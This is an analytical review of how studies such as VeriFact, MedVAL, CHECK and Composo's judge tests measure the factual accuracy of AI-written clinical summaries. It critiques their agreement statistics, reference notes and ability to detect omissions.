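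The researchers tested whether VeriFact, a checker they had built at Stanford, could do this kind of review automatically. It agreed with the clinicians' final labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. That conclusion is too strong, and neither percentage is a good guide to how many errors VeriFact finds.

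### How VeriFact works

VeriFact first uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to split the hospital course into claims, which are simple sentences that each state one relationship, such as "The patient has a history of COPD". The model does the same to the other notes in the patient's record, and the software stores the resulting facts in a searchable database. The researchers also tested a version that uses whole sentences instead of claims.

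For each claim, the software searches the record by meaning and by shared words for the most relevant facts, and another model re-ranks the results. Llama then compares the claim with the top results (50 facts in the best versions) and gives one of three verdicts, with a short reason. "Supported" means that the record fully supports the claim, "Not Supported" means that the record contradicts it or only partly supports it, and "Not Addressed" means that the record does not mention the matter.

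In the paper's main example, VeriFact accepts 27 of the 30 claims in an AI-written hospital course for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. One claim it rejects is that doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, they intubated him for a procedure. A clinician skimming the summary could easily miss this, because septic shock is a believable reason to intubate someone.

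In a less reassuring example from the appendix, VeriFact accepted a claim despite retrieving evidence against it. The claim was that a patient's altered mental state came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. VeriFact labeled it supported because a nursing note records that he took the wrong drug. But that note doesn't mention any effect on his mental state, and two physicians' notes among the retrieved facts attribute the altered state to infection.

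Errors can also enter at the first step, when a model splits the text into facts. One AI summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and an echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart), and said that they showed no sign of several conditions. From this, Llama extracted the claim that the echocardiogram showed no orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. That claim makes no sense, although the original sentence did. *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes that language models had split into facts, found large differences between models at this task. Gemini's facts were highly relevant and correct, while Llama-3 produced fewer facts and was inconsistent. VeriFact uses a model from the same Llama family.

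For the test, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two hospital courses, the clinician's original and one that Llama wrote from the notes. Three clinicians labelled each statement without knowing which text it came from, and they could search the patient's notes as a PDF. The majority verdict became the final label. For 478 statements, all three gave different verdicts, so two more clinicians reviewed those and discussed any remaining disagreements with a third.

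### Is it as good as a clinician?

On the AI-written hospital courses, the best version of VeriFact agreed with the final labels on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. The paper's abstract compares VeriFact's result for sentences (92.7%) with the clinicians' result for claims (88.5%), but on claims alone VeriFact's agreement is only 0.3 percentage points higher.

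There is a less obvious problem too. The clinicians' figures compare one person with another, while VeriFact's compare it with a majority, and a majority is easier to agree with. When two clinicians call a claim supported and the third disagrees, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. This makes it possible to estimate how often a single clinician matched the majority:

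agreement with the majority ≈ (1 + agreement between pairs) / 2

The result is about 94% for claims and 92% for sentences. By this standard, VeriFact matches a typical clinician on sentences and is about five percentage points behind on claims. The estimate somewhat favors the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote helped form the majority. But VeriFact also had an advantage, because Chung and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings on the same 100 patients and reported the best.

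The number of facts that the search retrieved was the most important setting. With the other settings unchanged, agreement on claims was 70.9% when the judge was given five facts, 77.3% with ten, 85.3% with 25 and 88.8% with 50. A search that returns only a few facts can miss the one that supports a claim, leaving the judge without evidence for it. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most that the researchers' hardware could handle, so some of VeriFact's remaining mistakes probably occur because the search missed relevant facts.

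The journal version appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives its main result as 93.2% agreement, again compared with 88.5% among clinicians. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, describe the data release for this version, which has 13,070 statements and includes verdicts from Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The additional models are useful because in the first version the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them, and a model might be lenient with its own writing. By the arithmetic above, though, 93.2% is still roughly the agreement one would expect between a single clinician and the majority.

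According to *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, a CAP Today news round-up that also covers VeriFact, Chung and colleagues acknowledge that all the AI summaries came from one model and one pipeline. Another model or pipeline might make errors that are easier or harder to spot.

VeriFact did worse on the hospital courses that clinicians had written. In the first version of the study, it matched about 65% of the final labels for claims, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 73.3%. Much of the disagreement was over whether a claim was "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". When the researchers merged these two verdicts, VeriFact's agreement rose to 79.2%. The clinicians who wrote the hospital courses also knew things that VeriFact could not find, because MIMIC-III lacks notes from ordinary wards and outpatient clinics, and no database records everything said at the bedside.

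The same thing would happen in ordinary use whenever a clinician edits an AI draft to add something the patient has just mentioned. The addition may be the most up-to-date fact in the note, but the checker will find no support for it. Chung and colleagues expect agreement on claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% in that situation.

### Why high agreement can mean little

All these percentages combine agreement on sound claims with agreement on errors. Since most claims in an AI summary are sound, a checker can score well without finding any errors.

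Suppose a batch of summaries contains 1,000 claims and clinicians consider 50 of them unsupported. A check with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 45 of the 50, but it also flags 95 of the 950 supported claims, so 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are correct. It agrees with the clinicians on 900 of the 1,000 claims (90%), whereas a check that never flags anything would agree with them on 950 (95%).

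| | Check with 90% sensitivity and 10% false alarms | Check that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Correct flags | 45 of 140 (32%) | No flags |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 95% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0 |

AC1, which Chung and colleagues report alongside raw agreement, is also higher for the useless check. Kappa ranks the checks correctly in this case, but it still combines missed errors and false alarms in one number. A hospital needs to know about each separately, because missed errors go into the record, whereas false alarms take time from a clinician who reviews every flag.

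An overall agreement of 93% shows little about how well a check finds errors. In the same batch, the check would be wrong 70 times. It could have caught every error and raised 70 false alarms, or missed all 50 errors and raised 20 false alarms. Anyone choosing a checker should therefore ask for its sensitivity and positive predictive value on unsupported claims, measured on text with a realistic share of errors. In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4.7% for half the flags to be right.

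Chung and colleagues calculated these measures for each verdict. They found that VeriFact was good at recognising supported statements and worse at separating the two negative verdicts. One of its best configurations never used "Not Addressed" for a sentence from an AI summary, so they could not calculate a positive predictive value for that verdict. Merging the two negative verdicts raised overall agreement on AI-written sentences only from 92.7% to 92.8%. Such a small change is expected when most sentences are supported, because the overall figure then depends little on how a checker labels the rest.

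### Clinicians disagree about the errors

The clinicians also often disagreed with each other about which statements were unsupported. At least one of the three chose "Not Supported" for 3,402 statements. Among these, pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time, depending on who had written the text and whether the statement was a sentence or a claim. AC1 was between 0.00 and 0.09, which is close to the level expected by chance.

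Part of this drop comes from how the statements were chosen. The selection leaves out every statement that all three clinicians accepted, which is where they agreed most, and includes every statement that a single clinician rejected by mistake. Suppose three careful reviewers check the 1,000 claims from the example. Each independently catches 80% of the real errors and wrongly rejects only 2% of the sound claims. Any two reviewers would agree on 95% of all claims, but on only about 50% of the claims that at least one of the three rejected.

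The clinicians in the VeriFact study agreed less than these imaginary reviewers, though they had three verdicts to choose from and so had more ways to differ. When one of three clinicians dissents, one of the three pairs still agrees, which gives an agreement of about a third. Based on this and the 478 three-way splits, all three clinicians chose "Not Supported" for only an estimated 4% to 8% of the statements that at least one of them had given that verdict.

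Some of these disagreements must be oversights. The typical patient had 25 notes averaging 375 words each, and a reviewer who missed one line could reject a claim that the record supports. Others are differences of judgement about what counts as full support. Chung and colleagues mention both possibilities, and they used majority votes to reduce the effect of individual habits. But a label that won by two votes to one is weak evidence that a statement is unsupported, and when VeriFact disagrees with such a label, VeriFact may be right. This uncertainty mostly affects the measured sensitivity and predictive value for unsupported claims, because there are few of them and many of their labels are contested.

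The clinicians agreed well on supported statements, so their labels are still useful, and the results don't show that they were careless. A checker that reliably recognised supported statements would save reviewers much of the work. But the study provides much better evidence that VeriFact can confirm sound text than that it can find errors.

### Weaker results from other checks

Hospitals that cannot send records to an outside company may want a judge that runs on their own computers. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested six such judges in Moscow. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they ran in compressed form on two graphics cards.

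The researchers had six other language models summarise the Russian-language records of 30 patients for a radiologist about to describe an abdominal CT scan. Groups of three radiologists then agreed on ratings for each of the 180 summaries. They scored relevance, completeness and three other qualities from 1 to 5, and gave a yes/no rating for hallucinations. The judges rated the same summaries, and the researchers used Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the two sets of ratings matched.

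The best judge reached a W of 0.76 for relevance and 0.73 for completeness. For hallucinations, the six judges scored between 0.37 and 0.55. These numbers look better than they are, because when W compares only two sets of ratings, it is tied to the ordinary rank correlation between them:

W = (1 + rank correlation) / 2

Two unrelated sets of ratings therefore give a W of about 0.5. The comparison here seems to be between two sets, with one consensus rating and one judge's rating for each summary. If so, the best result for relevance would correspond to a correlation of 0.52, which is moderate. The results for hallucinations would correspond to correlations between −0.26 and 0.10, which is hardly any agreement. However, yes/no ratings produce many ties, and ties lower W unless the calculation corrects for them, so the judges may have done somewhat better on hallucinations than this suggests.

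The automated checks both missed errors and flagged correct statements. One summary added that a patient abused alcohol, which was not in his record, and the judge did not flag it. In another case, the judge reported that a chest X-ray of 4 April 2025 was missing from the source, although the source contained it. A third case required medical knowledge: the summary described a squamous cell carcinoma of the lung as non-small-cell lung cancer, and the judge flagged this as unsupported. Squamous cell carcinoma is a type of non-small-cell lung cancer, so the summary was right, though it had interpreted the record instead of repeating it.

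Longer instructions with detailed descriptions of the hallucination ratings improved three of the judges and made the other three worse. The numerical scores were also unstable across rating scales. A Mistral model rated the completeness of one summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5 and 6 out of 7, but 4 out of 10, although it named the same faults each time. Borisov and colleagues advise against using LLM judges to look for hallucinations, especially in complex medical text. Their evidence supports that advice for small judges like these, but they did not test larger models.

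A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed with clinicians much more closely on a different task. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which o3-mini scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The intraclass correlation between its scores and the clinicians' was 0.82, where 1 means identical scores, and the median difference was zero. The model took 22 seconds per summary, while the physicians took about ten minutes.

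This is good evidence that such a judge can help developers compare two summarisers, but weaker evidence that it can produce trustworthy flags, because a judge and a physician can both give a summary 4 out of 5 for accuracy while objecting to different sentences. In the same study, adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4o and some other models worse judges, so a hospital can't assume that a judge will stay accurate when the prompt changes.

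Older metrics can agree with human reviewers for the wrong reason. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) compared automatic metrics with detailed human labels of errors in AI-written hospital courses. Metrics with no training on clinical text correlated well with the labels, but they relied too much on how closely a summary copied its source. Copying is a reasonable clue to faithfulness, since the source usually supports a copied sentence. But a metric that rewards copying will penalise accurate paraphrasing and be little help in telling which of two heavily reworded claims is false.

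*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) found that a detector's results on planted errors did not reliably predict its results on natural ones. The researchers planted errors by removing facts from conversations between patients and clinicians. In the telephone example, this would mean deleting the cough from the transcript but keeping it in the note, which turns a faithful claim into a hallucination at a known location. The natural errors were hallucinations that language models produced when summarising conversations. General-purpose detectors struggled with the clinical material. The researchers also built detectors for this task that count unsupported facts, and these did generalise to natural errors.

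Training a judge for medical text also helps. *MedVAL* (2025) describes a way to do this with synthetic examples, so physicians do not have to label the training data. Physicians graded 840 AI outputs from six medical tasks to test the judges. Training raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 66% to 83%. An F1 of 83% still leaves a substantial number of missed errors, false alarms or both, and the score would probably be lower in a clinic where errors are rarer.

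### Is a flagged error a real one?

In most of these studies, clinicians judged a text without seeing the software's output. A clinician using a checker instead looks at a sentence the software has flagged and decides whether the flag is justified. This should be easier than searching a whole record for errors, because the reviewer already knows where to look.

In a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement with each other was only fair (AC1 = 0.24). Part of the reason may be that clinicians apply different standards, for example in how much inference they allow.

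If the clinicians had only two verdicts to choose from, genuine or not, an AC1 of 0.24 means they agreed on at most 62% of flags, because chance agreement as AC1 defines it cannot exceed 50% with two options. Two clinicians reviewing the same 100 flags would then disagree about at least 38 of them, so a checker's positive predictive value would depend heavily on which clinician reviewed its flags.

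## Does a supported statement have to be a correct one?

Suppose that a checker and every clinician who reviews its work agree that the source supports a claim. It is natural to conclude that the claim is correct. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. The checker labels the claim as supported.
2. The label is right, so the source does support the claim.
3. What the source says on the matter is true, of this patient or of medicine, today.
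4. The claim is therefore correct.

A claim that the software labels "supported" is correct if the label is right and the source is accurate. A faithfulness score measures only the share of claims that get this label. Comparisons with clinicians, such as the VeriFact study, test whether the labels are right. The accuracy of the source usually goes untested, because the software has only the source to check against. If 3% of "supported" labels are mistaken and another 5% rest on a wrong statement in the source, up to 8% of the claims labeled "supported" could be wrong without affecting the score.

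### Where the reasoning breaks

The simplest way for a supported statement to be incorrect is for its source to be wrong. If speech-recognition software had transcribed "five days in all" as "nine days in all" during the telephone call, the note would list nine days of doxycycline, and a check against the transcript would find no error. Similarly, a clinician who copies yesterday's assessment into today's note also copies its mistakes, and both notes then support a summary that repeats them. If a record assistant quotes a guideline that has since been replaced, its advice is outdated even though it matches the source.

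A model that tidies up a transcript can also turn garbled speech into false certainty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models extract lists of facts from the transcripts of 57 mock consultations, which contained speech-recognition errors. (The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools.) With the first version of the prompt, 19 of the 57 lists still had material problems after a round of corrections. One of the four causes was that the model had presented a guess about garbled audio as fact. Any check that used such a list as its source would have treated the guess as established. Later versions of the method reduced the number of lists with material problems to 4.

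Retrieval adds another risk because, when the source is a long record or a library, the checker uses only the passages its search returns. A passage about last year's admission may seem to support a claim about this year's, and a passage about adult doses may seem to support a wrong dose for a child.

The judge may also have learned the same medical errors as the writer from similar training data. This matters because deciding whether a source supports a claim often takes medical knowledge. If the writer inferred bronchitis from a short cough and an antibiotic, a judge built on the same model could well accept the diagnosis for the same bad reason. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

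An unsupported claim can also be correct. In *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators with biomedical degrees labelled 2,740 sentences from 200 plain-language summaries, mostly of reviews published by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. The people who wrote the scientific abstracts also wrote the summaries, so You and Guo assumed that every sentence was true. The annotators classed 44% of the sentences as added explanations, such as definitions and background, and 66% of those had no counterpart in the abstract. A strict check against the abstract would therefore flag about 29% of all the sentences, even though they are presumably true. The exact share is uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were additions (kappa 0.43). Another dataset that You and Guo used has a label for true but unsupported sentences, "factual hallucination".

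### When the source is another AI note

Errors in the record matter more when AI tools both write and read it. In a companion audit, Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial scribes had put physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. Once a clinician signs such a note, the invented examination becomes part of the record, and a later summary that repeats it is faithful to that record.

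Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, studied a subtler error, which they call diagnostic overcall. In their example, a patient keeps asking whether a cancer has come back, so the clinician, who would not otherwise have mentioned it, writes that a recurrence is unlikely. An AI model may interpret this to mean that the clinician is actively considering a recurrence. The researchers wanted to know whether such a possibility, once in the record, would appear in later AI summaries.

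The experiment used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database also used for VeriFact. For each admission, a Qwen model reworded a passage from an existing note, then made a second version that added a diagnosis found nowhere else in the record, phrased as an unresolved possibility. Another model, Gemma 4, wrote one hospital course from the record with the reworded passage and one from the record with the planted diagnosis. The two records differed only in the planted diagnosis. Some planted diagnoses often accompany the patient's main disease, and others rarely do.

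The planted diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in that of the original in 24.6% of cases when it was related to the main disease and 16.1% when it was unrelated, a difference that could be due to chance. Among five other models that wrote summaries, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The two models that an LLM judge had rated most accurate on the original records repeated the most planted diagnoses. When a different model added the diagnoses to the records, Gemma's rates fell to 10.2% for related diagnoses and 8.3% for unrelated ones, perhaps because that model's additions were shorter.

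The summaries nearly always presented the diagnosis as a possibility and almost never as confirmed. The prompt had told the models to write only from the notes and to preserve any hedging. A check against the altered record should pass the statement because the record mentions the diagnosis.

Liu and colleagues instead scored the summaries against the hospital courses clinicians had written, using ROUGE, BERTScore and three ratings from an LLM judge. These scores hardly changed either. Only 2 of 70 comparisons showed a detectable difference, no more than expected by chance. One extra possibility in a long hospital course has little effect on a score for the whole text.

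One of the researchers, a clinician, then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. The clinician and the LLM evaluator agreed in 22 pairs on whether the planted diagnosis had spread. However, the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be overcalls, meaning open possibilities that the record did not support. Most of the others were reasonable given the record. The researchers had checked that each diagnosis was absent by searching for its official title and some synonyms, but this search could miss a condition recorded under another name.

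Of the 14 genuine overcalls, 7 reached the summary, and the clinician judged 5 of those 7 likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The researchers deliberately chose half the pairs from cases in which the evaluator had found spread, so 7 of 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls spread in general. The main rates also include planted diagnoses that were not really errors, but only 3 of the other 10 planted diagnoses in this small sample spread, so there is no sign that they inflated the rates.

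No one knows how often this happens in hospitals. MIMIC-III predates AI scribes, so the researchers had to create all the AI text themselves. About 95% of the diagnoses they planted used the official title word for word, which clinicians rarely do. The study is therefore better evidence that standard scores can miss such an error than of how common the error is.

Even AI notes without planted errors made later summaries slightly worse. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted AI summaries of earlier notes until they made up half the record. An LLM judge rated the accuracy of the summaries of the hospital stay generated from these records 0.47 points lower, on a five-point scale, than when copied snippets of human notes filled the same space. In a separate comparison, rewording copied human notes with a model made little difference, so the effect seems to come from the content of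 the AI summaries. The hospital-stay summaries included more claims that were missing from the clinician's version, but barely more that contradicted it. Some of these extra claims may have been true, because a clinician's text is an imperfect standard.

### Errors in the reference notes

Fox and colleagues examined how imperfect that standard can be. They had models compare clinician-written notes from two public datasets with transcripts of the same consultations. PriMock57 contains mock British primary-care consultations with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American visits. Developers often score AI scribes against these notes.

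All 53 usable notes from PriMock57 and all 45 from ACI-Bench had at least one material discrepancy with their own transcript, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Including minor discrepancies, the PriMock57 notes had 1,030, of which 574 (56%) were missing facts. Most of the rest were plain errors or cases of lost uncertainty, such as when a clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

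Models did the auditing, so the averages partly depend on which faults models rate as material. Fox and colleagues found very little agreement between two leading models rating the importance of the same details (kappa 0.18), although agreement was much higher (0.66) between another pair that used a written rubric. An audit that finds a material fault in every note probably also applies a stricter standard than ordinary practice does. The researchers acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the transcript. Their results show that these notes differ a great deal from the transcripts, but not that the notes are clinically poor.

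The differences still distort any score that takes the notes as the truth. Suppose a consultation establishes 20 facts, and the reference note leaves out six and gets one wrong. It then contains 14 statements, 13 of them right. A scribe that records all 20 facts perfectly will match the reference on only 13:

precision = 13/20 = 65%

recall = 13/14 = 93%

A second scribe that reproduces the reference, including its error and its gaps, will score 100% on both measures, so an evaluator would rate the worse note higher. This matters less if two scribes are equally thorough, because errors in the reference then affect both scribes roughly equally. But a developer who tunes a scribe to such a reference will train it to leave out what the clinician left out.

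### Reading the evidence or guessing

A supported claim does not show that the model used its source. A model told only that a patient had phoned about a cough might well write that she should call if she becomes breathless, because that is common advice. The transcript of the call would support the claim, although the model had never seen it. Filling in common advice in this way would produce errors when a patient's case was unusual.

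Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, propose a way to detect this. They give a model the same prompt twice, once with the patient's evidence and once without it, and measure how much of the hallucination the evidence removes:

index = (unsupported rate without evidence − unsupported rate with evidence) / unsupported rate without evidence

Suppose two models each produce 13% unsupported claims when they have the evidence. Without it, the first produces 60% and the second 20%. Both have a faithfulness score of 87%, but the evidence makes much more difference to the first model, which has an index of 0.78, than to the second, which has an index of 0.35.

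Gonehal and colleagues tested four models on 119 lung cancer cases from a public research database. With evidence, the share of supported claims varied only from 81.9% to 93.2%, while the index varied from 0.336 to 0.984. A low index can mean that a model repeats what it would have written anyway, or that it sensibly declines to answer without evidence and so has little hallucination to remove. To tell these apart, they also measured how much each model's answers with and without evidence overlapped in meaning. GPT-5.4-mini had a low index but an overlap of only 3.2%, which they interpret as appropriate refusal.

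They also argue that the index reverses the safety ranking that faithfulness alone would give, but their own figures make this hard to accept. With evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 93.2% of its claims supported and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash had 81.9%. Without evidence, Gemini 3 made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 64.8%. Gemini 3 did worse both times, so ranking the models by faithfulness alone seems to have put the safer one first. The index helps show whether a model depends on its evidence, but a model can also get a higher index by inventing more when it has no evidence.

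### Checking against medical knowledge

For general medical claims, a checker can use medical knowledge as its reference instead of the text the writer was given. This comes closer to testing correctness, but the reference can have gaps and errors.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, used a knowledge graph, a network that links medical concepts by relations such as "is a symptom of". Theirs, the Unified Medical Language System, has 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relations. Their checker, FAITH, has GPT-4o reduce an answer to simple claims, such as that a dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis, a lung disease. It then finds both concepts in the graph and scores the shortest path between them:

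claim score = similarity of relations / path penalty

The similarity measures how closely the relations along the path match the one in the claim, since a disease is linked both to drugs that treat it and to drugs that are unsafe for people who have it. The penalty grows with the length of the path, and faster if the path runs through very general concepts, which connect almost everything. The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

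Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.70, higher than any other method tested. FAITH was less good at locating errors. When clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified those claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. The clinicians' choice was partly subjective, but a reader who relied on FAITH to find the worst claim would often look at the wrong sentence.

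If FAITH cannot find a concept in the graph, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score, so an invented drug might not lower it. FAITH also performed worse when Zhou and colleagues deleted a fifth of the graph's concepts or added false links. A claim can also be true in general but wrong for the patient. For example, amoxicillin treats pneumonia, but the patient on the telephone should not take it because it is a penicillin.

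*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes CHECK, a system that combines a database of clinical trial summaries with a second check that needs no database. For each answer, an LLM judge decides separately whether the database supports it and whether the database contradicts it. CHECK counts an answer as a hallucination only if the database contradicts it and does not support it. If the database does neither, CHECK records a coverage gap. If it does both, CHECK records an error by the judge or in the database.

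The researchers asked a Llama model 15 questions about each of 100 trials, and varied what the model could read before answering.

| What the model could read | Supported | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Both supported and contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Raw trial record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Database summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

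Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report this as a reduction in hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. The reduction came from giving the model more to read, and in the best condition it read the same summaries that the judge used to mark its answers. The 0.3% therefore measures how often the model contradicted summaries it had been given. The same Llama model wrote the summaries, produced the answers and judged them, so any misunderstanding of a trial could affect all three steps.

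The reference itself can be wrong. One of the summaries describes a trial that tested an experimental treatment for a childhood brain tumour in 11 patients, with no comparison group. It concludes that the trial was "successful in demonstrating the efficacy and safety" of the treatment, which a trial of that size and design cannot establish. An answer that repeated this conclusion would still count as supported. Human reviewers scored a sample of the summaries against the official trial records, but the database covers 68,000 trials, too many for people to check in full.

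The second check in CHECK looks for instability. Five language models read the answer, and the software records how probable each of them finds every word. The researchers expect a true statement to get similar, confident predictions from different models, while an invented one should produce uncertainty or disagreement. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the probability of each possible next word. Entropy is low when one word is much more likely than the rest, and high when many are about equally likely. A classifier that combines entropy with measures of disagreement between the models reached an AUC of 0.95 on the trial questions.

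That result may overstate how well the classifier detects false answers, because the researchers took the training and test examples from answers based on either the full summary or the title alone. The classifier could have learned to recognise answers written with little information, which is easier than recognising false ones. It also did well on sets of medical statements in which GPT-4o had planted errors, though planted errors can be easier to detect than natural ones.

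Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the stability check. If a falsehood is common in the training data, all the models may assign it a high probability, and the classifier will pass it. The database can catch such an error if its own entry is right, and CHECK sends cases to a person when the two checks disagree. If the database has no relevant entry, only the classifier can check the answer, and the design calls for a person to confirm the result. The researchers reviewed 20 such answers and agreed with the classifier on 19. These were the ten it rated most likely to be hallucinations and the ten it rated least likely, so the review shows little about the harder cases in between.

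### Scoring additions separately

Plain-language summaries need two references, because they both restate research and explain it. You and Guo's checker sorts a summary's sentences into restatements and added explanations. It checks restatements against the abstract, and additions against the abstract plus passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of clinical articles. To check a sentence, it picks a key phrase, generates a question that the phrase should answer, and looks for the answer in the reference.

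When the researchers tested the additions alone, against versions that GPT-4o had falsified, the AUC rose from 0.73 with only the abstract to 0.81 with all three references. The AUC for restatements was 0.95 with only the abstract. But on another set of summaries, written by AI models, the full method reached only 0.66, lower than most of the simpler methods it was compared with. You and Guo attribute this partly to poor labels in that dataset. They also found errors caused by retrieval. In one, the retrieved passages did not contain the right answer, "pregnancy", and the software answered "cycle control" instead.

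Their method averages the two kinds of sentence into one score, which hides the difference between them. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) scores them separately. Five models summarised Cochrane reviews for lay readers, and GPT-5.2 judged the summaries. It compared restated claims with the abstract and added claims with five passages retrieved from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and gave half credit for partial support.

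| Summaries by | Restated claims | Added claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| GPT-5.2, adapted to the reader's profile | 0.952 | 0.509 |

All three would look nearly flawless if the score counted only the restated claims. The lower scores for additions are a reason to check the additions, but they don't mean that a third or a half of them were false. A claim also loses credit when the five passages don't cover it, and research papers seldom explain basic terms. Textbooks might have supported more of the definitions. Adapting a summary to its reader may have introduced more errors, or only more claims that are hard to find in PubMed.

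The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 test claims. Some of the summaries it judged were its own, which could have biased its scores in their favour, although it gave GPT-4o the higher score for additions.

Even a true addition can mislead readers. In another part of the study, 50 lay participants questioned a chatbot about reviews before reading a summary. One review had found that certain programmes in childcare settings had little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The chatbot told one participant what such programmes often include, and Chan and colleagues report that the participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions. A description like that could pass a check against medical literature and still lead the reader to believe that the programmes work.

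## Do the checks notice what a note leaves out?

A faithfulness score counts only the claims a text makes, so a missing fact cannot lower it. If the clinician deletes the invented chest examination from the telephone note, and the checker accepts the bronchitis as a reasonable inference, the note scores 4 out of 4 even though it still omits the penicillin allergy. A note that said only "three days of cough" would also get full marks.

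An LLM judge that reads both the transcript and the note could in principle do better, because the allergy is in the transcript. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues, the Composo researchers who audited the reference notes, published a large test of whether such judges detect missing facts. The judges mostly missed these omissions, but they were good at detecting added or altered facts.

### One planted error per note

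A test like this needs notes with known omissions. Fox and colleagues had models list the facts in each transcript, audit the lists, and correct the clinician's note to match. They then made flawed copies of these clean notes, each with one error, which gave 500 pairs. The flawed copy lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main results use 495 of the pairs, from 112 consultations.

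Deleting a fact completely was hard because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts (32%) appeared in more than one place, and a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal. The researchers therefore sorted the omissions by how much of the fact remained. In 150 pairs nothing remained, in 86 a fragment did, and in 57 the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

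The eight judges all used the same GPT model with its reasoning switched off, but they differed in three ways. The prompt told each judge either to check only that the transcript supported the note or to look for missing information as well. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each judge either once or eight times with the answers combined.

The researchers scored the judges in two ways. In the paired test, a judge succeeds if it rates the flawed note below its clean version. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.50. This test shows whether a judge responds to the error at all, but people who use a scribe have no clean version to compare. In the single-note test, the judge sees one note and either flags it or doesn't, and the researchers compare how often it flags flawed notes with how often it flags clean ones.

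In the paired test, the eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The low end of the omission range is a little unfair, because four of the judges were told to check only faithfulness, and an omission is not an error by that standard. But the other four were told to look for missing information and still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

None of the eight checks was useful on single notes. The best of those that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding "and complete" to the prompt mostly made the judges flag more notes, with or without omissions. The judge that gave one yes/no answer went from flagging 10% of the notes with an omission to flagging 40%, and from 9% of the clean ones to 32%.

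One change of wording did better. The prompt for Composo's production judge said that omissions were not errors. Just removing that statement did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1% of clean notes. The researchers also tried GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the judge's mistakes, but the gains disappeared on new consultations.

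### Other notes and other models

Fox and colleagues checked whether the high scores for added content held up on errors they had not planted themselves. They ran the best of the eight judges on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians labelled the errors. The judge reached an AUC of 0.811 on MEDEC, compared with 0.575 on the planted omissions. The two tasks are not quite the same, because MEDEC has no transcripts and the judge had to recognise a clinically wrong statement from the text alone.

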